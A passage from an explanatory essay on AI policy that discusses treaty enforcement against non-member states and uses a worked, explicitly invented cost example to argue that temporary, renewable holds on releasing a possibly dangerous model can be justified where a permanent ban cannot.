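This consent is the treaty's main advantage over unilateral sabotage, but it doesn't extend to countries that stay out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, argued in Time magazine in 2023 that states should be willing to bomb an unauthorised data centre even at some risk of nuclear war. Using force lawfully against a country outside the treaty would generally require authorisation from the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have vetoes there, so they could allow action against a third country but block it against themselves. A treaty could begin with sanctions and a cut-off of chip supplies, which are far less likely to start a war than bombing.

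### Limits that expire

If officials wait for proof of danger, a limit may come too late to be effective. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), nobody can recall every copy. Acting early could mean giving up large benefits to prevent a danger that didn't exist. A temporary limit reduces both risks if officials use the time to learn more about the danger.

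Suppose releasing a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, a permanent ban on a model would prevent 40 units of benefit, and a 90-day hold would prevent 2. Tests during the hold catch 90% of dangerous models, which the government then bans, and clear all the safe ones. In the table, the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous.

| Response | Average cost at a 2% chance of danger | Better than release if the chance is above |
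|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | |
| Hold for 90 days and test | 4.7 | 0.23% |
| Permanent ban | 40 | 4% |

A disputed forecast of 1% or 2% is therefore enough to justify the hold but not the ban. The ban is a better choice than the hold only above 28%. These figures are invented, but they show why a forecast can reasonably support a short restriction when it can't support a permanent one. By the same reasoning, police can briefly stop someone on weaker evidence than they need for an arrest.

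The benefit comes almost entirely from the tests. If they caught only 10% of dangerous models, the loss from the hold would be 20.1 units, slightly more than from releasing the model at once. Each renewal adds another 2 units, so 20 holds in a row, lasting about five years, would cause as much loss as the ban. The July FRONTIER text guards against this by requiring a new finding for each renewal and making each order state what would end it. It also lets the Secretary restrict only some users or uses, or lift the restriction when a developer adds a particular safeguard, so a model with dangerous hacking capabilities could stay available for other work.

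Temporary limits on AI development aren't fully reversible. During a hold, a rival may overtake the company, and patients may die waiting for a treatment that the hold delays. Officials may also renew an order out of caution, like judges who detain defendants to avoid blame. A court can correct some of this excessive caution by asking what the last 90 days of testing found.

The government also has to prepare before an emergency. A 45-day order is too short if officials spend the first month recruiting testers and arguing over access to the model. The July text requires the Secretary to apply any published methods, but if nobody has published one, the finding can rest on the Secretary's own judgment. Building tests and hiring staff restricts no one, so a government could do both now, even if it accepted the lowest estimates of the danger.
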